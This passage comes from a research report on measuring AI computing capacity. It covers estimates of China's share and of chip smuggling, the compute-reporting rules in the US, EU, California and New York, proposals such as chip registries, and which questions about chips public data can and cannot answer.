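The low and high totals assume that every estimate is wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably not very close to either. If the Commerce Department's 200,000 were the correct count of all Ascend chips made in 2025, the total could fall slightly below 1 million, but the evidence of stockpiled dies and memory makes that unlikely.

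The central estimate of China's total is about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity, close to the 10% share in Epoch AI's customs analysis. Smuggled chips don't increase the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include them. Counting them as Chinese means subtracting them from another owner's total.

Smuggling contributes by far the most to the range. Its low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e, compared with 300,000 for domestic chips and 200,000 for legal imports. Rental would add as much uncertainty only if Chinese companies could be renting as many as 1.3 million H100e, more than 6% of the world's capacity. That seems high, but no public data rule it out.

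Huawei's output may be the larger uncertainty for capacity added in 2026. Epoch AI estimates it at 880,000 H100e, more than Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 combined. If Huawei had made only the 300,000 910Cs at the top of Patel and colleagues' forecast, it would have added about 230,000 H100e.

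## Reports that the law requires, and what the public sees of them

Governments can require companies to report information that outsiders would otherwise have to estimate. The United States began requiring reports on the largest training runs and clusters in 2024, and the European Union and California now require reports on the largest models. Regulators do not publish most of what companies report.

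### The US rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most capable models to describe their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power to the department.

The department started with a mandatory survey of developers in January 2024. As Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) explains, the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. That September, the department proposed to replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), had two triggers:

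- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second

Companies would have notified the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of anything above these thresholds, including anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

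It would take about 50,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold by their 8-bit speed, or 101,000 by their 16-bit speed. The rule didn't specify a number format, although the phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster one. The choice of format would matter less today, because a single building at OpenAI's Abilene site, with about 47,000 Blackwells, would exceed the threshold either way.

The wording on training left more room for dispute. The rule applied to any single run above 10^26 operations, and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 8 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, both below the threshold. The definition also didn't clearly cover the generation of synthetic data, since the model generating the data isn't learning.

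The proposed list of questions covered only models and left out the location and computing power of clusters, which the executive order had specifically required. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was a minimum.

Researchers would have learned almost nothing from the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for AI developers, because the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing the developers' answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. The department still hadn't finalized the rule in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on the first day of his second term.

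### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. All or nearly all of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP are older models.

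Developers of general-purpose models, except some open models, must also keep technical documentation that gives the training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. The Commission's AI Office can ask for it. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which includes the number of parameters but not the training compute. The public has no right to either set, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

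The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A complete list would help researchers who now have to guess which closed models are above the threshold. But it wouldn't exactly match the set of models above the threshold, because the Commission can add a smaller model and a developer can argue that a larger one poses no systemic risk. The list also wouldn't need to show whether a model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train or a hundred times that.

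In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on how to count training compute. Developers can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. That margin is much smaller than the error in Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores, which were off by an average factor of 2.2 in its own test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, but they matter because only the Commission enforces this part of the Act.

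The legal count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which most public estimates leave out. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens written by a much larger model, the usual formula gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the compute used to write the data brings the total to about 8.6 × 10^23. The guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This model is below that threshold by the usual formula but above it by the legal count, so even a researcher who knew its parameters and training tokens exactly could be wrong about its legal status.

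### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count that explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model above the threshold.

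Neither document has to state the training compute. A report published under SB 53 is only weak evidence that a model took more than 10^26 operations, because a developer may publish the same kind of report for a smaller model. Developers can also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Larger developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a subject on which public usage figures provide almost no information. The state exempts these submissions from its public records law, but starting in 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without company names.

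New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Federal law may override both. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the recent and pending state laws, including one in Illinois, into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily block certain state AI laws. Researchers could lose information if federal law overrode the state laws without keeping their public reports.

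### A framework that the government won't release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for giving the federal government access to certain models before their release. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Compute is no longer the trigger, so an outsider couldn't work out which models the framework covers even with exact figures for every model's training compute.

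The framework is also secret. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, lists basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) describes the lawsuit the nonprofit filed on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the government's AI testing framework. Two weeks later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had handed over 132 pages, though Marcus thought they revealed very little. The two sides also reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses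 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

The government did provide an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government says covers the legal authority for the framework
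- 28 messages to AI developers naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model

The government cites national security for the framework and the messages. It also says the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The index doesn't show whether the framework includes questions for developers about their training compute, cluster size or anything else about their chips.

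It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access, and OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that this amounts to licensing. If he is right, developers may be giving the government a lot of information that no law requires, with no published rules on what the government can ask for or who can see the information.

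Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified test, should serve only as a screen, backed by tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and other checks. Compute is an attractive trigger because it is measurable and a developer knows it before training begins. But a developer can stay just under a threshold or improve a model after training with little extra compute. A published compute threshold would at least let outsiders check whether the government was examining roughly the right number of models.

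### What regulators know that researchers don't

| Regime | Status | Who is covered | What authorities receive | What the public receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 14110 and the Commerce rule | Order revoked; rule never took effect | Runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, security, test results, cluster details | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models; notification above 10^25 FLOP | Notification; training compute, time and energy | List of systemic-risk models; summary of training data |
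| California SB 53 | In force | Models above 10^26 operations | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California | Incident reports | Safety frameworks |
| Order 14409 | Operating, voluntary | Models that pass a classified test | Early access to models; other details secret | Only the order itself |

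The regulators' own knowledge has large gaps. The AI Office can learn how much compute went into a model, but the Act doesn't give it ongoing reports of a developer's experiments, inference or total computing capacity. California asks about risks and incidents, not chips. The Commerce rule was the only one of the five designed to identify large clusters. The energy reports that data centers send to the European Commission don't separate AI from other uses.

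Even when a regulator has good figures, outsiders can't tell whether it uses them well. They can't see whether a developer underreported its compute, or whether the regulator noticed. Public records have already helped with this kind of check. Without a public record of how many turbines xAI had permission to install at its Memphis site, critics could not have compared that number with aerial photographs of the turbines there.

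### Proposals for narrowing the gap

The international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed would fill the largest data gap. In a typical design, the manufacturer registers each chip when it leaves the factory, and the buyer and seller both confirm every later sale. Owners also report rentals and destroyed chips. The registry would replace most of the guesswork about who owns Nvidia's chips, and the rental reports would help with the harder question of who uses them.

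A registry's reliability depends on how well its entries can be matched to physical chips. Smugglers can move serial-number stickers, as they allegedly did in the $2.5 billion case. A cryptographic key built into the chip would be much harder to copy, and inspectors could check it remotely, but adding keys to the many millions of chips already in use would be difficult or impossible. A registry could start with ordinary serial numbers, as long as nobody treated it as proof that a chip was where its owner said.

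Heim and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to keep and report records, much as banks verify their customers and report suspicious payments. Executive Order 14110 had begun to do this for foreign customers, whose identities cloud companies were to verify, and to tell the government when one trained a very capable model. Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to domestic customers whose training passes a threshold, giving regulators a second source to compare with developers' reports.

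The comparison works less well when one company is both cloud provider and developer, as Google is. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use, but the company would still be reporting on itself. The comparison also works less well when a developer uses several suppliers. If Anthropic did 7 × 10^25 FLOP of a model's training at Amazon and 7 × 10^25 at Google, neither supplier would see a total above 10^26. The regulator would have to collect records below the threshold and add them up. Heim and colleagues also warn that customers could disguise their work or move to countries with looser rules, so they consider international adoption essential.

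These proposals would mainly inform governments. The simplest way to help researchers would be to publish totals. Suppose five developers report their computing capacity and the regulator publishes only the sum, 8 million H100e. A developer with 2 million learns that the other four have 6 million between them, but not how much each has. If there were only two developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A national total would therefore be fairly safe to publish, but a total for a state with one large campus would reveal that site's capacity.

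Some research needs individual records, which regulators could share with researchers in confidence. Approved researchers already work with US census records in secure facilities, where officials check their results before release. Regulators could also run some analyses themselves, without giving outsiders access. For example, Epoch AI tested its method for estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was public, so nobody knows how well it works on the closed models it is meant for. The AI Office could compare the method's estimates for closed models with developers' documentation and publish only the average error.

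### The case against disclosure

The most concrete objection concerns trade secrets. Training compute can reveal other parts of a developer's method. If a rival knows that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and guesses from its speed and price that it has 100 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives the amount of training data:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 100 billion) = 50 trillion tokens

Developers could reasonably want to keep that number secret. But a regulator could publish only that the model took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, which would put its training data anywhere from 17 trillion to 167 trillion tokens. That range would be nearly useless to a rival, and researchers could still count the models above a compute threshold.

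Publishing figures late would also protect developers. The world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so a figure published a year late would describe a stock of chips about a third the size of the current one. Rivals would learn little from it about a company's present plans, but researchers could still use it to correct their methods. For example, one old number in a statement from Amazon about its Trainium2 chips led Epoch AI to correct a large overestimate.

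Physical security justifies withholding some facts more than others. Satellite images and building permits already reveal the locations of the largest data centers, so hiding their addresses achieves little. Attackers would gain much more from knowing which building holds a model's parameters or how its security works. Under the Commerce rule, BIS would have collected information of that kind, and it called the data "extremely sensitive" when it asked for advice on storing them. That sensitivity is a reason not to publish such details, and a reason for regulators to collect no more of them than they need.

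Disclosure could also help foreign rivals, who would learn about American capacity without revealing their own. This objection is weaker for models than for chips, because DeepSeek and Alibaba already publish more about how they train their models than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Chinese chip owners, however, have good reason to fear sanctions if they reveal what they have, and no American or European law could make smugglers report their chips. Better disclosure in the West would therefore leave estimates of China's computing capacity about as uncertain as they are now.

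Finally, where reporting is voluntary or enforcement is weak, companies may report less, or less honestly, if they expect publication. But even with a promise of confidentiality, only about a third of eligible European data centers reported their energy data. Checks against cloud companies' records, along with penalties, would probably improve accuracy more than confidentiality does.

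## Where the estimates agree and where they clash

Only the sales and shipment counts are meant to cover all the AI chips in the world. Researchers can check these counts against figures on power, individual sites and company spending, but only if those figures don't depend on the counts.

### Fifteen million H100s and 10 gigawatts

In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e. If every chip were an H100, rated at 700 watts, Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74 for servers and other computing equipment would give:

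15 million × 700 watts × 1.74 ≈ 18 GW

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the hardware needed just over 10 GW, which seems about 8 GW too low.

Most of the gap arises because the two figures cover different things. Epoch AI specified that its 10 GW was for the chips alone, "before accounting for the power overheads of servers and data centers". The Decoder omitted that qualification. Without the 1.74 multiplier, 15 million H100s would draw 10.5 GW.

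Newer chips do more work per watt, but this explains only about 1.2 GW of the 8 GW gap. All the rows of the sales table that Epoch AI published in late January add up to 18.1 million H100e and 11.8 GW, or about 650 watts per H100e, which is 7% less than an H100 uses.

| What the figure covers | Power for 15 million H100e |
| --- | --- |
| Chips only, if all were H100s | 10.5 GW |
| Chips only, actual mix | 9.8 GW |
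| All computing equipment, actual mix | 17.1 GW |
| Whole data centers, including cooling | 20–25 GW |

The saving is small because older and weaker chips offset much of the efficiency gain from newer ones. Nvidia's B200 uses about 475 watts per H100e and Google's TPUv7 about 410, but the old A100 uses 1,270 and the reduced-performance H20 uses 2,670. H20s provide about 1% of the capacity in the table but use 5% of the power.

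The range for whole data centers is wide because Epoch AI uses different multipliers for overheads. It multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, but its method for individual data centers implies 2.1 to 2.4, and the sales dataset's FAQ says "roughly twice". For 12 GW of chips, multiplying by 2.5 instead of 2 adds 6 GW, almost as much as New Zealand's peak electricity demand.

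The figures of 10, 18 and 30 GW are therefore compatible, but they all start from the same chip count, so they can't confirm it. A better test is Gartner's estimate that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025, excluding cooling, which is an average of 10.8 GW. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, the January table implies that the equipment in service could have drawn an average of about 12.5 GW that year.

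The servers in Gartner's estimate would then have to run at 87% of full power day and night. That seems too high, so Gartner may include servers that Epoch AI leaves out. The comparison is still evidence that Epoch AI didn't greatly overcount chips, because half as many couldn't have used that much electricity. It is much weaker evidence against an undercount. Gartner's electricity figure is also an estimate.

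### Datasets that depend on one another

To estimate a data center's computing capacity, Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from its ownership estimates, which divide up its sales estimates. If it is wrong about when Google switched to the TPUv7, the error would affect the sales total, Google's holdings and the capacity of Google's sites, so the three datasets would still agree.

Epoch AI also uses its analysis of data centers to estimate xAI's chips and, in part, Amazon's. It says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates a site's chips. That should work, but the datasets still share many assumptions about prices and chip types.

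The estimate for OpenAI is easier to check. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 GW into about 1.7 million H100e, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. OpenAI also reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which Epoch AI finds would pay for a broadly similar number of chips at plausible rental prices.

The 46% figure for the data center dataset's coverage is one Epoch AI estimate divided by another. If Epoch AI cut its world total by 4%, about the size of its Trainium2 correction, coverage would rise to 48% with no new sites added. A mistake about the chip mix could raise both estimates and leave the percentage unchanged.

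Epoch AI has also adjusted some estimates to match the figures they are compared with. Its *Changelog* describes a bug that made the Nvidia model use higher prices than the researchers intended. Fixing the bug raised the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own figure, so the researchers raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back to almost what it had been. Using Nvidia's figure this way was sensible, but it means that the model's close match on those chips isn't a real test of the model. The 15% shortfall for Blackwells is more informative because the researchers didn't adjust the model to remove it.

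Trainium2 is an even better test because Epoch AI made its first estimate before Amazon disclosed anything. That estimate turned out to be nearly 80% too high. One miss doesn't establish an error rate, but it suggests the method is much less accurate for companies that disclose little than for Nvidia.

The cooling model has a similar problem, because the researchers tuned it on their reference sites. A fairer test would be to fit it to half of those sites and use it to predict the other half.

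### Disagreements over the number of chips

IDC's count of AI chips shipped in 2024, just over 7 million, looks fairly close to the 8.5 million or so in Epoch AI's January table, but the details don't match:

| Chips in 2024 | IDC | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 5.1 million | 4.3 million |
| Other AI chips | 1.9 million | 4.1 million |

IDC may include cheaper GPUs such as Nvidia's L40, which Epoch AI counts as zero. It may also leave out some of the small chips that Epoch AI includes, such as a million of Amazon's older Trainium and Inferentia chips. Whatever the reasons for the two differences, they offset each other, which is partly why the totals are close.

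Analysts' estimates also conflict with company disclosures. Omdia estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle bought 975,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, equal to about 36% of Epoch AI's count of H100s and H200s sold that year. But Nvidia said cloud companies accounted for roughly 45% to 50% of its data center revenue. Omdia's estimate dates from late 2024 and may miss purchases at the end of the year, or Epoch AI's total may be too high. For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted analysts' estimates of these shares to fit Nvidia's disclosures, so their agreement with Nvidia isn't independent evidence.

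Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 chips, although Meta had said it planned to buy about 340,000 Hoppers that year. Meta never confirmed whether it did. It may have bought fewer than planned, or Omdia may have missed some.

The disagreement about wafers is smaller but more systematic. In every quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that TSMC shipped 4% to 13% more 3-nanometer wafers than SemiAnalysis did. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low. Dividing TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis's counts gives about $20,800 to $22,700 per wafer, so a modestly higher price would remove the gap.

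### Sold, installed and powered

Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but later that year said it took weeks. The delay between a recorded sale and the chips running can be longer for chips that go to a server assembler first.

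Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, thinks the delays are much longer. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, he argued in spring 2026 that at most a million of Nvidia's three million Blackwells were in service. He had found few data centers that broke ground in 2023 or 2024 and had fully opened. He would be surprised if more than 3 GW had come online anywhere in the previous two years.

Zitron is right that sales data can't show whether a chip is in a warehouse. But failing to find sites is weak evidence that they don't exist, since even Epoch AI's satellite searches have found sites with only about half of the world's capacity. OpenAI says its capacity grew by 1.7 GW in 2024 and 2025. That is more than half of Zitron's 3 GW, yet OpenAI used only around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI capacity.

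Zitron also suggests a more promising test. Companies start to depreciate equipment when they put it into service, so a rise in depreciation should show how much they have installed. He divides the cost over 24 quarters and assumes $50,000 per chip. Microsoft's depreciation rose by $969 million in the quarter in which it claimed to have added a gigawatt, which Zitron doubts. His method gives:

$969 million × 24 ÷ $50,000 ≈ 465,000 chips

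Those chips would need about 970 MW at 1,200 watts each with the 1.74 multiplier. Zitron had expected a gigawatt to add at least $2 billion, apparently because he left out the rest of the server's power. The close match could be a coincidence, since depreciation also covers buildings and ordinary servers, but his own test supports Microsoft's claim better than it supports his argument.

Zitron also accuses Epoch AI of getting the capacity of individual sites badly wrong. He puts the first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 117 MW, based on a 2023 permit application, while Epoch AI lists 369 MW. The application isn't strong evidence, because plans can change after a company applies for a permit. At Abilene, Zitron's sources gave him 103 MW of IT power per building, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

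Disagreements about future capacity are larger because some figures count planned projects. Zitron cites a Wood Mackenzie report that 25 GW of data center capacity entered the "funnel" in the last quarter of 2025. The property company CBRE reported that customers took up only about 2.5 GW in the main markets during all of 2025. Both figures could be right, because most projects in the funnel weren't finished and CBRE left out smaller markets.

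Even a finished data center may have no power. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* that two projects in Santa Clara, California, might stay empty for years because the local utility wasn't ready to supply them.

### Relying on Epoch AI

Many of these comparisons are between one Epoch AI estimate and another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists separate databases of chip sales, chip specifications and chip imports, all updated in November 2026. Other publications reuse Epoch AI's data, so the same figure in three places may come from a single estimate. GDELT Cloud's *AI Compute (Epoch AI)* redistributes its data on models, chips and data centers, and Stanford HAI and Kumar and Manning also built on Epoch AI's data.

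Epoch AI makes its work unusually easy to check by publishing much of its code, allowing free reuse of its data, and keeping a record of its corrections. Anyone can repeat the power calculation from the January table. Doing so reveals that the table wrongly lists a million older Amazon chips as drawing no power, but these chips make up only about 1% of the capacity, so the error hardly affects the total.

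Outsiders can't check the inputs from private analysts and experts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that its ownership estimates are no substitute for proprietary industry research.

Nobody appears to have published an independent count with open code and detail comparable to Epoch AI's. Rerunning Epoch AI's code would catch programming errors, but a full replication would also need new evidence on prices and chip types. A second research group could provide that evidence and would make the field less dependent on Epoch AI, which could change its priorities or lose funding.

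Funding could also create conflicts of interest. According to Epoch AI's 2025 impact report, Google DeepMind commissioned its study on AI in 2030. Epoch AI also estimates how many chips Google owns and how much computing capacity DeepMind uses. There is no sign that the commission affected those estimates, but this would be easier to judge if another organization with different funders produced its own.

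### How the kinds of evidence compare

The error figures in this table come from tests against disclosed figures where those exist. Otherwise, they come from the researchers' own ranges or the spread between plausible assumptions. The independence ratings are judgments about how much each kind of evidence relies on the others.

| Evidence | Typical error | Delay | Coverage | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
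| Chip sales from company accounts | 8–15% for Nvidia; nearly 80% for Trainium2 before Amazon's disclosure | Months | Over 90% of world capacity | Medium: public revenue, but analysts' prices and some tuning |
| Ownership estimates | Largely untested; about 20% either way for Google's TPUs | Months | Five companies own over 70%; much of the rest is "Other" | Low: divides up the sales estimates |
| Prospectuses | Small for dollars; up to a factor of five when converting to computing work | Months to a year | Four AI developers | High |
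| Lists of announced clusters | A factor of two or more for China's share | Months | 10–20% in early 2025 | High, but owners choose what to announce |
| Satellite images and permits | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; chip counts worse | Weeks to months | 46%, with a range of 30–79% | High for power; low for chip counts |
| Electricity data | About a factor of two for chips at one site | A year or more | Very few individual sites | High for meter readings; low for models based on shipments |
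| Model documentation | Around 10–30% with good documentation; a factor of two or more from test scores | At release, if ever | Poor for the largest recent models | High for disclosed details; low for test scores |
| Usage figures | A factor of ten or more when converting to chips | Weeks to months | A few companies | High, but companies choose what to publish |
| Customs and court records | A factor of two or more for smuggling | Months to years | Perhaps a quarter of smuggling | High for customs records; low between smuggling estimates |
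| Legally required reports | Up to 30% allowed for training compute in the EU | Weeks for regulators; often never for the public | Mainly the largest models | High, but mostly secret |

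## Research questions that public data cannot answer

Some questions about AI chips are open because nobody has done the work yet, but public data can't answer others because the evidence would look the same whatever the answer was. To tell which kind a question is, a researcher can take two answers that can't both be true and list the traces each would leave in company accounts, satellite images, customs records and other public sources. If the lists differ, the researcher can compare them with the evidence. If they match, more analysis of the same sources won't help, and someone has to produce a new record.

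Public data cannot show whether Anthropic trained its latest model on Google's chips or Amazon's. Anthropic rents both, and Google's and Amazon's data centers would look the same from above, and their accounts would show the same payments, whichever chips it used. Public data is more useful for checking total deliveries. For example, it counts against the claim that sellers had delivered 10 million H100e by the end of 2025 instead of 20 million. If that claim were true, Nvidia's customers would have paid about twice the reported prices, and Nvidia's own unit totals would be wrong.

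The table sorts the main questions by this test. "Within a factor of two" means the true figure probably lies between half and double the best estimate.

| Question | How well public data answer it |
| --- | --- |
| How much AI computing capacity have chip designers sold? | Within a factor of two |
| How much does each of the largest US companies own? | Within a factor of two |
| How much does each leading developer use? | Within a factor of two |
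| How much power can a known large data center supply to its computers? | Usually within a factor of two |
| How much capacity is inside China? | Within a factor of two |
| How much have smugglers brought into China? | Wide range |
| How much training compute did a closed model take? | Wide range |
| How many models are above a compute threshold? | Wide range |
| How many chips does a company need to process its tokens? | Wide range |
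| Which cluster trained which model? | Not answerable |
| How does each developer divide its computing over time? | Not answerable |
| How many sold chips stand idle? | Not answerable |
| How many large models do developers never release? | Not answerable |
| Do developers combine many small sites for one training run? | Not answerable |
| How much have export controls slowed Chinese AI? | Not answerable |
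| Do compute thresholds single out the riskiest models? | Not answerable |

The question about China's total compute is in a better group than the one about its smuggled compute because the legal and domestic parts of the total are less uncertain. The question about leading developers' compute moved to a better group in September 2026, when Epoch AI published ranges for five of them. Even the widest range, for Google DeepMind, is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e, with a central estimate of 1.6 million.

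### What the field's own agendas ask

Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. A halt would depend on finding the chips, so they ask where the largest AI data centers are and how many chips could not be found quickly. They also ask whether China's access to compute is "sufficiently constricted" and how long a country that broke an agreement would need to build a secret data center.

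*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists 101 example questions about the technical tools that governments would need. Several concern how chips are being used. One is whether processor activity could reveal if a data center is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Another is how efficiently developers can train a model on many small clusters, and how anyone could detect an attempt to do so.

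Outsiders have since made good progress on estimating how many chips exist and where they are. Barnett and Scher's question about the largest data centers has a reasonable answer for sites with nearly half of the world's capacity, and their question about the total stock of AI hardware has a better one. Reuel and colleagues wanted maps of the supply chain, partly to help catch smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a database that opened in October 2026 uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States.

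Researchers have made much slower progress on finding out what the chips are doing. Barnett and Scher flag some of their questions as best suited to governments or AI developers, usually because the work requires access that outsiders don't have. Classifying workloads also requires such access. Reuel and colleagues would base a classifier on data that cloud companies already collect, so even a perfect one would help those companies and perhaps a regulator, but not the public.

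### Five missing records

Matching a model to the cluster that trained it would require the developer's job logs, which record which machines worked on each run. A cloud company that rented out the machines has part of the same information. Ríos and colleagues found public reports linking both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainiums, but neither company says which hardware trained which model. They also note that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed models.

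This gap affects decisions about which government should enforce a rule on training. A country can write a law for all training within its borders, but it is hard to enforce if nobody can show where a run took place. Knowing the location of every cluster wouldn't be enough, because customers can use many of them remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out.

A developer's scheduling records would show how it divides its chips among research, final training runs, customers and its own staff. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took a larger share in 2024. Yearly averages like these wouldn't show whether a developer serves customers during the day and runs experiments at night.

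Public figures don't show how much of Google's compute serves its AI laboratory. Epoch AI cites the company's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but that half includes both businesses using DeepMind's models and outside companies doing their own work. Denain and Wu call reliable data on compute spending the "binding constraint" on their research. More spending data would help, but a budget line for R&D still wouldn't separate compute used for a training run from compute used to run thousands of AI agents doing research. A government needs that distinction to decide whether rules on training are enough or whether it must also regulate how developers use their models internally.

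Idle chips are either not yet installed or installed with no work to do. Owners and server assemblers have the installation dates, and site operators know how busy the chips are. If installation takes one to two quarters, about 4 million to 8 million H100e had been sold but weren't yet running at the end of 2025. The delays are assumptions, and the Epoch AI analysis acknowledges uncertainty about exactly how much was operating. There is no comparable public estimate of installed but unused chips.

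The number of idle chips matters to a government considering a ban on new sales. A ban would stop buyers' growth within weeks if they have few chips in storage, but they could keep expanding for months if they have 8 million H100e, more than four times the central estimate for all of China.

Public spending figures can't show how many large models a developer trained but never released. That information is in the developer's own list of its training runs. Final runs of released models accounted for only about $500 million of OpenAI's estimated $5 billion in R&D compute spending in 2024. At the midpoint of the prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million. The other $4.5 billion could have paid for 18 unreleased runs of that size, or it could all have gone to smaller experiments.

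Denain and Wu doubt that there are many very large hidden models. They think it likely that companies either released their largest models or built their unreleased commercial models by lightly retraining released ones. But this reasoning doesn't cover models that developers keep for their own research. Whether such large models exist affects when legal duties should begin, because a duty to publish a report at release doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company.

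Finally, a developer could spread one training run over many small sites, which from outside would look much like unrelated sites serving customers. The developer's logs would record the run, and the network operators between the sites could see the traffic. Ten sites with 10,000 H100e each could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, or in a month if slow connections between the sites halved their efficiency. Each site would be about 10 megawatts, roughly the size at which satellites start to miss data centers.

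Developers may have ordinary reasons to spread training over several locations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading cluster would need 9 gigawatts of power by 2030 and suggests that companies may use several sites to avoid needing that much power in one place. Negotiators of an international agreement would have to decide how large a cluster can go unmonitored. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic and relying on intelligence agencies. Lowering the maximum size would make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled operator might be able to disguise the traffic.

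### How much have export controls slowed Chinese AI?

A government deciding whether to tighten or loosen export controls would like to know how far Chinese AI would have advanced without them. Nobody can observe that, and the facts each side cites tend to be consistent with the other side's view as well.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the leading American ones. Chinese developers might have caught up if they could have bought any chip they wanted, or they might have trailed anyway because they have less money. Brookings says that Chinese laboratories, especially startups, have limited capital, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

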